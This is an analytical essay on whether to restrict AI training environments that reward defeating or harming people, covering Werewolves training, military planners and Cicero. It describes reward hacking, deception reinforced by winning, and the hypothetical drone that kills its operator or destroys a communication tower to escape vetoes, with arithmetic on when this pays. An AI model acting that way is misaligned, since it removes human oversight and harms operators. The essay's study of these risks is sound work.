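# Restricting AI training environments that reward defeating or harming humans

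## How a training environment turns rewards into behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A system acts in a setting, usually a simulated one, a rule scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high scores more likely. Many of the settings that AI laboratories buy or build are mundane, such as a code repository with a bug in it or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Others reward the system for beating, deceiving or killing people, or opponents that represent people.

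He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots) on party games with hidden roles. In one game, Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly Werewolves and know each other, and the other four are villagers. Each night the Werewolves choose someone to kill, and each day the survivors speak once each and then vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when no Werewolf is left, and the Werewolves win when they are at least as numerous as the villagers. The model in training plays one of the six players. When the game ends, the software gives it a positive reward if its side won and a negative one if its side lost. The software also penalises moves it cannot parse, and scores nothing else. A Werewolf that persuades the villagers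 to execute an innocent player therefore gets the same reward for winning as one that wins any other way.

The other example is a planning tool for small US Army units. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a prototype that runs in a military simulator, on a digital copy of a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. A squad of about ten soldiers has orders to destroy an enemy squad of the same size. Here the scoring is a price list:

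| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends in success) | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed (ends in failure) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One own soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time runs out (5,000 steps) | 0 |

There is no entry for surrender or capture. The tool is a research prototype, but Smack Technologies' Omega, a commercial planner for military strikes, also uses reinforcement learning, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Accelerates Military AI Deployment with Smack Technologies Funding* (2026).

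### The basic terms

A *training environment* is the setting in which a system acts, together with the rule that scores its actions, called the *reward function*. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers, found that the industry often uses "environment" to mean only the software around the model and treats scoring as part of the "task". A restriction needs to include scoring in its definition because the same simulator can support very different training. The air-combat simulator in *BVR Sim* (2026) computes its reward as a weighted sum of terms, including missile hits, missile evasion, survival and victory, and users can set any weight to zero. A user who keeps only the evasion and survival terms trains a system to stay alive, using the same aircraft and physics.

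The *policy* is the learned mapping from what the system observes to what it does. In both examples it is a neural network, a large mathematical function. Training adjusts the function's numbers, called parameters. A *playthrough*, called an episode, rollout or trajectory in papers, is one run from start to finish.

In *self-play*, a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. He and colleagues also tried this, with one policy controlling both teams, but in their main runs the opponent was a fixed, stronger model from another developer.

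A *zero-sum game* is one in which whatever one side gains the other loses, so the rewards always add up to zero. The score in Atlatl, a combat simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School, is zero-sum. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, compute it as the blue side's points for damage and captured cities minus the red side's. Whether a game is zero-sum depends on its reward function, not its story. *StarCraft II* (2017) offers two ways of scoring the same computer war game. One gives +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, which is zero-sum. The other is a running score that rises as a player mines resources and falls as it loses units, which is not. A restriction on zero-sum games would therefore cover chess, which harms nobody, but miss AGAMOTTO, which assigns values of 0.45 to an enemy's death and 0.50 to a friend's and is not zero-sum.

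### What the system is trained to maximise

The aim of reinforcement learning, in the standard notation of OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on the subject, is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right],\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is a playthrough and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward per playthrough, averaged over the playthroughs that the policy tends to produce. Many systems also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. With AGAMOTTO's discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward a hundred decisions away counts for about 37% of its full value.

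The formula does not include the designer's intentions. *Social Impact*, a textbook page, gives the example of a delivery robot rewarded for having no undelivered mail, which could get a perfect score by putting the mail in the garbage. This is called reward hacking.

AGAMOTTO's early results may be a mild case. In the baseline version, the squad collected an average of 7.75 points per playthrough over the second half of training and killed no enemies. Corbett's explanation is that the policy settled too early on a locally good solution, and the reward values suggest that this solution was to keep approaching the enemy. If the system makes a decision at every step, approaching for 5,000 steps at 0.002 points each earns 10 points, while destroying a squad of ten earns 9.5 and ends the playthrough. Of the five versions that Corbett tried, only the one with the rewards for squad kills and losses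 switched off recorded any enemy kills. With one result per version, that could easily be luck, but it is a reason not to infer a system's behaviour directly from its reward function.

### One update by hand

He and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematics problems. The core of GRPO is simple enough to work out by hand.

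The model plays the same starting position eight times, with the same roles and the same seating. Its output is partly random, so the eight games differ. Suppose that it wins three and loses five, and that a win scores +1 and a loss −1. The mean score is

$$\frac{3\times 1+5\times(-1)}{8}=-0.25$$

and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around the mean, is $\sqrt{1-0.25^2}\approx 0.97$. Now subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation:

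$$\text{win: }\frac{1+0.25}{0.97}\approx +1.29\qquad\qquad \text{loss: }\frac{-1+0.25}{0.97}\approx -0.77$$

These are the weights (papers say advantages). The algorithm then changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}A_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where $A_i$ is the weight of playthrough $i$, $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th piece of text that the model produced in it, and $s_{i,t}$ is everything the model had in view at that point. That is, every piece of text from a won game becomes somewhat more likely, with a strength of 1.29, and every piece from a lost game somewhat less likely, with a strength of 0.77. He and colleagues add a term that pulls the model back towards its starting point, which limits how far it drifts. They repeat the procedure 180 times for their main result, with 36 starting positions each time.

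A rare success gets more weight than a common one. If the model won only one game in eight, that win would have a weight of 2.65. If all eight games end the same way, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that are hard but not impossible.

The weight also applies to every move in the playthrough, good or bad. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that useful questions, errors and later repairs all get the same credit, and proposes a finer-grained method. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the method in use to "sucking supervision through a straw" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Researchers are working on alternatives, but the main method is still to spread a single score for the outcome over everything the model did, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026),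 a practitioners' account.

Suppose the model plays a Werewolf and, in some of the eight games, falsely accuses a villager of being one. If it does this in all three wins and one of the losses, the weights of those games add up to 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = 3.10, and the update makes such accusations more likely. If it does this in one win and four losses, the sum is about −1.8, and they become less likely. The algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour tends to accompany winning, whether or not it is dishonest, and lying often helps a side that has to hide who it is.

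A designer can discourage the lie by penalising it, but only if the penalty is large enough. In the case where the accusation occurs in three wins and one loss, deducting one point from every game that contains it leaves the wins at 0, the dishonest loss at −2 and the four honest losses at −1. After the same steps as before, the accusation's weights add up to +1.51, so the update still encourages it. With a deduction of two points, the sum is −1.51 and the update discourages it.

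A reward that includes honesty also needs a way to detect lies. Game software can count votes and deaths, but recognising a lie in free conversation would probably take a second language model as judge. He and colleagues chose games to avoid such judges, which they describe as expensive, noisy and open to exploitation. Leaving honesty out therefore makes the reward cheaper and, in one sense, more reliable.

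### Training, testing and use

If the model's parameters are not updated, the same software only tests the model. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ranked ten language models by running them through a collection of 22 games, including Werewolves, without changing any model's parameters. The training runs described above use games from that collection. Barber and Denain report that environments are commonly used for both training and testing, though an employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training were ten to twenty times as common as requests for testing.

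Games between existing models can easily become training data for new ones. Before starting reinforcement learning, He and colleagues trained their models to imitate the winning players' turns in 292 games from tournament logs. The score used in a test is also not a reliable guide to the reward used in training. Black and Darken tested their system over 100,000 games using the plain Atlatl score, but in training they had multiplied its points by the share of its own force that survived and added a bonus at the end.

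Deployment, the use of a finished system on real tasks, is separate from the design of training rewards. An army could require an officer to approve every plan that AGAMOTTO proposes without changing the reward values used to train it.

### Narrow and general systems

AGAMOTTO's policy is a *narrow policy*, a system trained for one simulator or task and without general knowledge of the world. Its input is its own position and that of its objective, in the same form whether the objective is an enemy squad or a place on the map. Such a system could not have an attitude towards human beings. It can still contribute to deaths if people act on its output, as they are meant to do when the plan is sent back to a squad leader's map.

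The language models in the Werewolves experiment are *general-purpose models*. They could hold a conversation or write code before anyone trained them on party games, and they can still be used for those tasks afterwards. An update that makes a false accusation more likely in the game might therefore also change what the model says to a customer. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the test by He and colleagues is part of the evidence on carry-over, the appearance of learned behaviour outside the training environment.

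A model's *capability*, what it is able to do, differs from its *disposition*, what it tends to do. Its win rate as a werewolf in the game Werewolf is mostly evidence of capability, because the prompt has told it to win. The win rate is weaker evidence of disposition, such as whether the model would mislead someone when nobody has asked it to win anything.

The worked update shows why training can affect both what a model can do and how often it does it. The algorithm can only reinforce a false accusation that the model has already produced, so the model had some of the capability beforehand, and training first changes how often the model uses it. Over many updates, the accusations may also become more convincing. He and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how far this kind of training teaches new abilities and how far it only makes models use existing ones more often.

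More capability is dangerous mainly if somebody misuses the system, while a changed disposition could cause harm even without an ill-intentioned user. Evidence that training has made a system more capable doesn't necessarily show that it has changed the system's disposition, or vice versa.

Whether laboratories, armies or governments should restrict training environments that reward defeating or harming humans, or opponents that represent humans, depends on three questions. The first is whether what a system learns there carries over to the outside world. The second is whether a rule could stop the dangerous cases without unduly hindering the games, defence work and safety research that use similar rewards. The third is whether anyone could enforce such a rule, since the part of an environment that matters most may be a few numbers in a file.

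## What counts as rewarding the defeat or harm of humans

A chess program that beats a grandmaster defeats a person without harming anyone. Anyone who writes a rule about training environments therefore has to decide whether they mean defeat or harm.

Harm, unlike defeat, doesn't need an opponent, and it can occur even when the reward function gives no points for it. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes a hypothetical fleet of driverless cars that keeps learning after its release. The reward function deducts points for accidents, jerky movement and driving below the legal speed. One day every car stops, the passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off at exactly the legal speed. With nobody aboard to disturb them, the cars score almost perfectly, but the passengers are stranded. In the paper's other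 example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy learns that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and steers its conversations accordingly.

Defeat is fairly easy to define. The system is rewarded for making a person fail at something they are trying to do, such as winning a game or stopping an air strike. Harm is harder to define. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted account compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. The paper instead proposes comparing the agent's action with a chosen default action, and the choice of default can determine whether the action counts as harm. For example, a rescue robot that leaves someone in a burning building has harmed them if the default is to attempt a rescue, but not if the default is to do nothing.

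Defining harm is harder when several attackers act together. Suppose ten simulated soldiers fire at one man, and if any one of them had held fire, another would have hit him. On the simplest account, a shot harms the man only if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so none of the ten harmed him. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) discusses both this kind of account and a causal one, on which a decision harms a person if it is a cause of the harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern developed a causal account in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) because earlier definitions failed on examples so often that some philosophers suggested giving up the notion of harm. Their account compares the actual outcome with a default level of well-being. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes writing a definition of this sort into an AI system's safety specification,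 with a default that depends on the context.

Under a default of this kind, losing at chess does not count as harm, because someone who sits down to a game accepts that they may lose, and losing leaves them no worse off than the default. The same applies to poker for money, provided that both players know what they are playing against. But somebody has to choose the default for each environment, and a developer will tend to choose one that is convenient for them.

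### Four candidate definitions

A restriction could identify the environments it covers in at least four ways.

- *By content:* the rule covers an environment if its images, text or labels show a person being injured or killed.
- *By reward:* the rule covers an environment if some term in the reward function raises the score when a person, or a character that stands for a person, loses or gets hurt.
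- *By purpose:* the rule covers an environment if the people who build or commission it intend to use the trained system against people who have not agreed to compete with it.
- *By effect:* the rule covers an environment if a system comes out of training more able or more inclined to harm people than it went in, by a margin set beforehand on a named test.

An inspector could apply the content definition by watching a few playthroughs and the reward definition by reading some code. Applying the purpose definition requires contracts and interviews, and applying the effect definition requires training a system and testing it.

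The table below applies all four to eight kinds of environment. The sales simulator, the cyber range and the rescue simulator are constructed examples. In the sales simulator, the system talks to simulated customers and scores points for each sale. In the cyber range, a practice network for computer attack and defence, the system scores points for each machine it breaks into. In the rescue simulator, people are trapped in a building and the system loses points for each one who dies. The entries under "Effect" are estimates, since nobody has run the necessary tests on all eight.

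| Environment | Content | Reward | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | No | Yes, the opponent loses | No | Unlikely |
| Poker | No | Yes, the opponent loses | Only if the aim is to play unwitting people for money | Unlikely |
| Diplomacy (Meta's Cicero) | No | Yes for the moves, no for the messages | No, by Meta's account | Disputed |
| First-person shooter (*Quake III Arena*) | Yes in the original, doubtful in DeepMind's version | Yes | No | Unlikely |
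| Sales-persuasion simulator | No | No, it counts sales | Depends on the product | Possible |
| Air-combat simulator | Usually no, it shows aircraft | Depends on the wording | Yes | Yes, in capability |
| Cyber range | No | No, it counts machines | Depends on the customer | Yes, in capability |
| Rescue simulator | Yes | No, deaths lower the score | No | Unlikely |

Few people would want a restriction to cover chess or the rescue simulator, and most people who want a restriction would probably want it to cover air combat. The purpose and effect definitions match these preferences in all three cases. The content definition gets two of the cases wrong, and the reward definition wrongly covers chess and is unclear on air combat.

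### Where the definitions go wrong

The content definition fails most clearly on the shooter. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in a modified version of *Quake III Arena*. The modifications "reduce visual connotations of violence, but retain all core game mechanics". Players carry a "disc gadget", which works like the railgun in the original, and an opponent who gets hit has been "tagged" and reappears at their base after a delay. The original game falls under the content definition and DeepMind's version probably doesn't, though players in both earn points by aiming at people and shooting them. The developer of a shooter could therefore avoid a content rule by changing the graphics, while the rescue simulator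 would still be covered because it has to represent deaths to penalise them.

Google DeepMind applied a content rule when choosing games for SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) says the developers chose open-ended games "while avoiding games containing harmful content such as extreme violence". In one of the games they kept, players plan heists, avoid setting off alarms and get away before a timer runs out. *SIMA 2* (2025), on the successor system, thanks the makers of *Valheim*, a Viking survival game with plenty of fighting. The policy seems a reasonable way to keep gore out of the training data, but it doesn't test what the training rewards.

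The reward definition covers chess because of the word "loses". Deleting that word would remove chess, Go and poker in one stroke, but would leave the trouble with air combat, where engineers can write much the same incentive in very different terms. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which the simulator's reward was damage to the other aircraft. An agent inflicts damage while the opponent is between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second is

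$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

which is 1 at the closest range and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* (2023) there is no damage at all. The reward depends on distances and angles, and approaches +1 when the agent is directly behind the enemy and −1 when the enemy is directly behind the agent. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) pays its final reward only when a missile hits the opponent, and pays nothing for ramming. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a "killing reward". None of the terms in *BVR Sim* names a person.

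Of these five reward functions, the one based only on angles trains an essential part of the same skill as the one that mentions "killing", because fighter pilots get behind an opponent in order to shoot. An inspector looking for harm to people might still flag only the one that mentions "killing".

The file that the inspector reads may not contain the reward that the system ends up with. In *Quake III Arena*'s default scoring, a player gets 1 point for tagging an opponent, 2 if the opponent is carrying the flag, and 6 for capturing a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues used these values for some of their weaker agents but let the values evolve for the strongest ones. Thirty agents started with their own random values for 13 game events. During training, the software repeatedly replaced the losing agents' values with slightly altered copies of the winners', so no person chose the final value of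 tagging an opponent.

The reward definition fits only one of the two main parts of Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War, negotiate in private and then all move at once. They need alliances but often betray them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that the part that plans Cicero's moves relies on reinforcement learning through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how humans play. The part that writes its messages learned by imitating human players, using 40,408 online games with almost 13 million messages. Simulating whole conversations during reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation.

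The reward for winning trained Cicero's choice of moves but influenced its messages only indirectly, through a filter that discarded messages likely to worsen its position during play. Under the reward definition, a restriction would cover the part of Cicero that chooses moves and leave out the part that talks to people, although someone worried about manipulation would want roughly the opposite.

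Purpose is easier to judge for Cicero, if one believes its developer, Meta. In presenting Cicero, Meta quotes Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, who called such an agent "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI". But Meta also entered Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people who did not know during the games that one of their opponents was a machine. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later studied Cicero's honesty and persuasiveness with DARPA funding in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), and they hope such work will help people deal with deception by language models. The possible purposes therefore include cooperation, deception and defence, and the people involved may all be sincere about their aims.

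Even in air combat, the stated purpose can sound mild. The AlphaDogfight Trials, for example, were meant to increase trust in AI that flies fighter aircraft. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose. A company that trains such a model in a hundred environments might truthfully say that the purpose of each is to build a product it can sell for many uses.

The effect definition comes closest to what people worry about, but it is difficult to apply, as Cicero shows. Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's conduct as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) disagrees, and gives examples of Cicero making a commitment it never intended to keep, breaking a non-aggression agreement, and covering up a ten-minute outage with a story about a girlfriend.

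Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how deceptive Cicero was in 24 games of Diplomacy with people who knew a bot was taking part. Cicero won 20 of them. The human players suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they got from Cicero and 7.1% of those from other humans, so by that measure Cicero was about twice as deceptive as a person. The researchers also used software to detect broken commitments, meaning moves that a player promised and then did not make. Cicero broke commitments to humans in 0.76% of its messages, and humans broke commitments to each other in 1.5% of theirs, so by that measure Cicero was about half as deceptive as a person. However, only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real. Cicero was also less persuasive than the human players. Humans adopted 10.9% of the moves it suggested to them and 21.1% of those suggested by other humans.

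Neither result shows whether Cicero was more deceptive after its training than before, which is the test under the effect definition. It is also unclear whether communicating helped Cicero much. In 180 games against copies of itself, starting as France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while the most useful form of communication added about 0.2.

Also, a regulator who has to wait to see the effect of training can't prevent it. A developer could first train and test a small model, but then the rule would depend on whether the behavior of small models predicts that of large ones.

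### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone to a conference in London. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator approved or vetoed each strike. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. He said that when the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

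None of this happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such test, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original story. The story therefore provides no evidence of what drones do. But Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, and its plausibility can be checked with arithmetic.

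Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes four of them. A drone that obeys destroys six sites and earns 60 points. A drone that first removes the veto destroys all ten and earns 100. If killing the operator costs a penalty of $p$ points, it is still the better choice whenever

$$100-p>60,\qquad\text{that is, }p<40.$$

More generally, the penalty has to exceed the number of vetoes times the value of a site. Here are the totals for three penalties, with the communication tower as another option:

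| Penalty for killing the operator | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

A 50-point penalty removes the incentive to kill the operator, but destroying the tower still carries no penalty. Fifty points may also be too few. If the operator vetoes six sites in a later playthrough, removing the veto gains 60 points, so killing the operator yields a net gain of 10.

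The reward function awards 10 points per site destroyed and doesn't mention people, including the crews who presumably staff the missile sites, so an inspector using the reward definition would pass the environment. The trainers' correction adds a penalty for the operator's death, which makes the environment look safer on paper. But with a penalty of 30, the best-scoring behaviour still removes the operator's control.

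The designer could instead award points only for sites that the operator has approved. A drone that kills the operator at the start then earns nothing, because nobody is left to approve any sites. This one extra condition makes the rule much better, but not foolproof. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that when a human is part of the process that hands out rewards, the system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get them. If the simulator gave the drone a way to pressure the operator, the rule would reward it for extorting approvals.

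The War Zone asked the more basic question of why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. If the simulated drone can't fire at the operator or the tower, the problem disappears, at least inside the simulator.

The arithmetic also shows only which behavior would earn reward, and a system may never discover that behavior, just as AGAMOTTO's baseline squad never discovered the reward for kills. A drone that never happened to fire at its operator during training would not learn to do it.

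Published work on air combat contains the same kind of calculation. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* deducts 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft. The designers deliberately made this penalty larger than the reward for a kill, so an agent loses points if it destroys one friendly aircraft to get one kill. But if a kill is worth more than 1 point and destroying the friendly aircraft lets the agent make two extra kills, it gains points overall. The designers did account for multiple kills when they set the penalty for leaving the permitted area. It is 5 points, high enough that an agent with two kills still ends up below zero if it flies out.

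Stop Killer Robots' *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone* accepted the Air Force's denial but still treated the story as a reason for a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a treaty would regulate deployment. In the story, the operator did have control and could veto every strike, but the reward function gave the drone less reward when it obeyed a veto.

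### Whether the opponent has to be human

A real human opponent can be harmed during training, for example by losing money to a poker program under false pretences. When the opponent is a simulated person or another AI system, nobody is hurt in training, and the only concern is what the trained system does afterwards.

A lighter rule for environments without human players would miss almost all of the relevant training in games of pure opposition, because agents can learn to beat people without playing against them. Jaderberg and colleagues' capture-the-flag agents played about 450,000 training games against each other and none against people. When they were later tested against people, a team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play algorithms converge on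 a policy that no opponent, human or otherwise, can beat on average. In practice, self-play also works in some games that don't meet those conditions exactly, such as team capture the flag.

In Diplomacy, by contrast, a self-play program that was superhuman in the two-player version did badly in games with several humans because it had not learned how human allies expect each other to behave. Cicero needed records of human play to overcome this. So a system can learn how people respond to offers, threats and lies from opponents that imitate people, but not from copies of itself. If the concern is manipulation, training with realistic simulated customers is a more serious matter than training two programs to bargain in a private code.

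Whether the opponent is human can make no difference to what a narrow policy learns. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* concerns unmanned aircraft. If the target had a pilot but the same flight characteristics, every observation and reward would be the same, and so would the trained policy.

A language model, by contrast, reads a description of its opponent. Only experiments can show whether a model that learns to trick a "customer" behaves differently afterwards from one that learns to trick "program B". People do seem to treat humans and programs differently. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, the human players marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with about 2% of their messages to each other (45 of roughly 2,280). A model that imitates such players might well learn to make the same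 distinction.

It seems best, then, for a rule to depend on what the opponent represents rather than what controls it. An enemy soldier in a simulator represents a person whether a human player, a script or a copy of the system controls him, while a chess opponent represents only a player in a game.

### The definition that survives best

The drone story suggests a way to repair the reward definition. The inspector compares two scores instead of checking whether the reward function mentions people. The first is the best score that any behaviour can achieve in the environment. The second is the best score that a system can achieve while leaving everyone in the environment no worse off than a stated default. If the first score is higher, the environment rewards harm.

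In the notation of the earlier formula, let $\Pi$ be all the policies that the environment allows, and $\Pi_0$ the ones that leave nobody below the default. The gain from harm is

$$G=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_0}J(\pi)$$

and the rule covers the environment if $G$ is greater than zero. Call this the incentive definition. The people in question include simulated ones, whom the inspector treats as if they were real. The default includes any decision that a person in the environment is entitled to make. That clause is there for the communication tower. Destroying the tower doesn't injure the operator, but it does defeat him, by taking away a veto that he was supposed to have. A chess player has no such entitlement to win, so chess stays out.

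For the drone with a penalty of 30, the best total is 100 points and the best without harm or disobedience is 60, so $G$ is 40. It stays at 40 when the penalty rises to 50, because of the tower. AGAMOTTO also meets the definition, because the squad can always earn more by approaching the enemy and killing him than by only approaching him.

The sales simulator has the same structure as the drone. Suppose there are ten customers, each sale is worth 10 points, and the product suits only six of the customers. A system that sells only to those six earns 60 points, while one that talks all ten into buying earns 100. The four unsuitable customers take the place of the four vetoes, and $G$ is again 40. If the designer deducts at least 10 points for each unsuitable sale, the gain disappears and the rule no longer covers the environment, whereas under the reward definition the simulator would have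 passed with or without the deduction.

A related criterion from the theory of AI incentives needs only a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), if a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision through some variable to its reward, then the system can have an "instrumental control incentive", meaning that it could gain by controlling that variable. In the drone story, the chain leads from the decision to attack, through the operator's veto, to the points. The criterion establishes only that the incentive exists in at least one model that fits the diagram. The diagram is the same for a penalty of 30 as for a penalty of 50, though killing the operator increases the system's total reward in only one of those cases. It also doesn't show whether the system gains by protecting people or by harming them. In the rescue simulator,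 a chain leads from the system's decisions through the victims' survival to the score, and the incentive is to keep them alive. The diagram could therefore serve as a quick first screen, but the reward values would still have to be checked.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates incentives of this kind from intentions. An intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while an incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain from control over something. A rule about environments can rely on incentives alone, which gives it an advantage over the effect definition because incentives exist before any training takes place.

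The incentive definition has its own errors, and some of them are serious.

Nobody can calculate the best possible score in a complicated environment, but an inspector could train one system freely and another with harmful actions blocked, then compare their scores. If the unrestricted system scores higher through harmful behaviour, that is good evidence that the environment rewards harm. If it doesn't, the environment may still reward a harmful strategy that the training failed to find.

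The rule covers too much where some risk to people is unavoidable. In a realistic driving simulator, the only way to be sure of hitting no one may be to stay parked. Any reward for reaching a destination would then make $G$ positive, and the rule would cover every driving simulator. The default has to allow for the risk that a careful driver would impose. Triage raises a similar difficulty, since a rescue system may have to leave one person behind to save three. The rule also covers safety researchers who reward one model for attacking another, if the target represents a user.

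The default can also hide a problem. Suppose the rescue simulator awards 5 points for each person whom the robot carries out alive and deducts 20 for each one who dies after the robot has reached them. For a victim with an even chance of survival, an attempt is worth

$$0.5\times 5-0.5\times 20=-7.5$$

points on average, so the robot does better by never going near the badly injured. If the default is a robot that does nothing, this counts as harmless. If the default is an honest attempt at rescue, the environment rewards harm, and a well-meant penalty for deaths is the reason.

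Some of the content definition's weakness also remains, because the inspector still has to decide what the simulation represents. In DeepMind's game, $G$ is zero if the inspector treats tagging a player as only sending them back to base. If the inspector counts a hit from the railgun-like device as a shooting, $G$ is positive, and the rule covers an agent whose only skill is capturing flags. The rule does not cover the dogfight simulator that scores only angles and distances, because no aircraft in it is ever shot down. To cover that simulator, a restriction would have to add a test of purpose for systems meant for weapons.

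The incentive definition also does not cover the cyber range. The range contains machines and no people, so nobody in it can fall below any default, even though the skills learned there would be useful to someone who wanted to shut down a hospital. The definition identifies environments that reward harming people, but a system can learn a great deal about how to harm people in environments that don't reward it.

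## Military wargames and combat simulations used for training

Armed forces use AI in simulated wars in three ways, and only the first is plainly a training environment for the AI. In the first, a system such as AGAMOTTO learns from rewards in the simulation. In the second, a language model plays a president in a crisis game or referees the game. It usually doesn't learn from the game, because its developer trained it beforehand and the game doesn't change its parameters. In the third, officers play a wargame against an AI opponent for their own training.

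A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict, and the same software can serve all three uses. If the officers' simulated opponent plays well, its developers may have trained it by rewarding it for winning many simulated battles.

### Smack Technologies

Two former Marine special operators, Andy Markoff and Clint Alanis, founded Smack Technologies, which makes the strike planner Omega. In Cerebral Valley's interview *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, Markoff, the chief executive, traces the company back to 2016, when he and his colleagues planned strikes around Mosul in PowerPoint and crashed SharePoint every morning trying to upload the files. He says the company's models have a single purpose, "deterring and, if required, winning World War III".

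"There is no training set for World War Three," Markoff told reporters, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). The company therefore interviews people who have planned real strikes and uses what they know to build a simulated conflict. The simulation models physics, such as how an aircraft flies and what its sensors can detect. It also includes tactical habits, which the company encodes as limits on what the environment allows or as the personality of a simulated character. The team then runs a scenario, and experts review it frame by frame, marking what would never happen and why. After enough corrections, the scenario becomes a "seed scenario", and the team produces thousands of variations on it to train agents by reinforcement learning.

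Markoff compares this to making movies about World War III for the agents to watch, though the agents also act in them.

Markoff thinks that a precise enough simulation of the physics would lead to the tactics humans use today without any help from experts, but that it would take impossibly long to compute. His staff argue about which human habits to build in and which to leave open in case the humans are wrong. That choice may matter for safety as much as the scoring does, because agents that start from human tactics will mostly do things an officer recognises, while agents that explore freely may not.

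Markoff says the experts correct the scenarios, but he doesn't describe the reward function, including what earns points, the penalty for a civilian death, and whether the simulated theatre has any civilians in it. A restriction based on purpose would clearly cover Smack's environment without those details, but applying one based on incentives would require them.

It would also need a list of the actions the environment blocks. If the environment doesn't allow a strike on a hospital, for example, the designer has no reason to mention hospitals in the reward function, and the trained planner never learns to avoid them. This is fine as long as the finished product blocks the same strikes, because nothing in the policy will prevent them.

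### What Omega does

Omega does fires planning, the military's term for deciding what to strike, with what, and in what order. *Smack Technologies raises $61m* (Dina, 2026) reports that it generates options within minutes and repairs a disrupted plan in seconds. A commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects units and boundaries, and Omega proposes plans with the pros and cons of each. The goal is to sequence strikes over a month or two so that they systematically wear down an enemy force, according to *Defense startup’s AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026).

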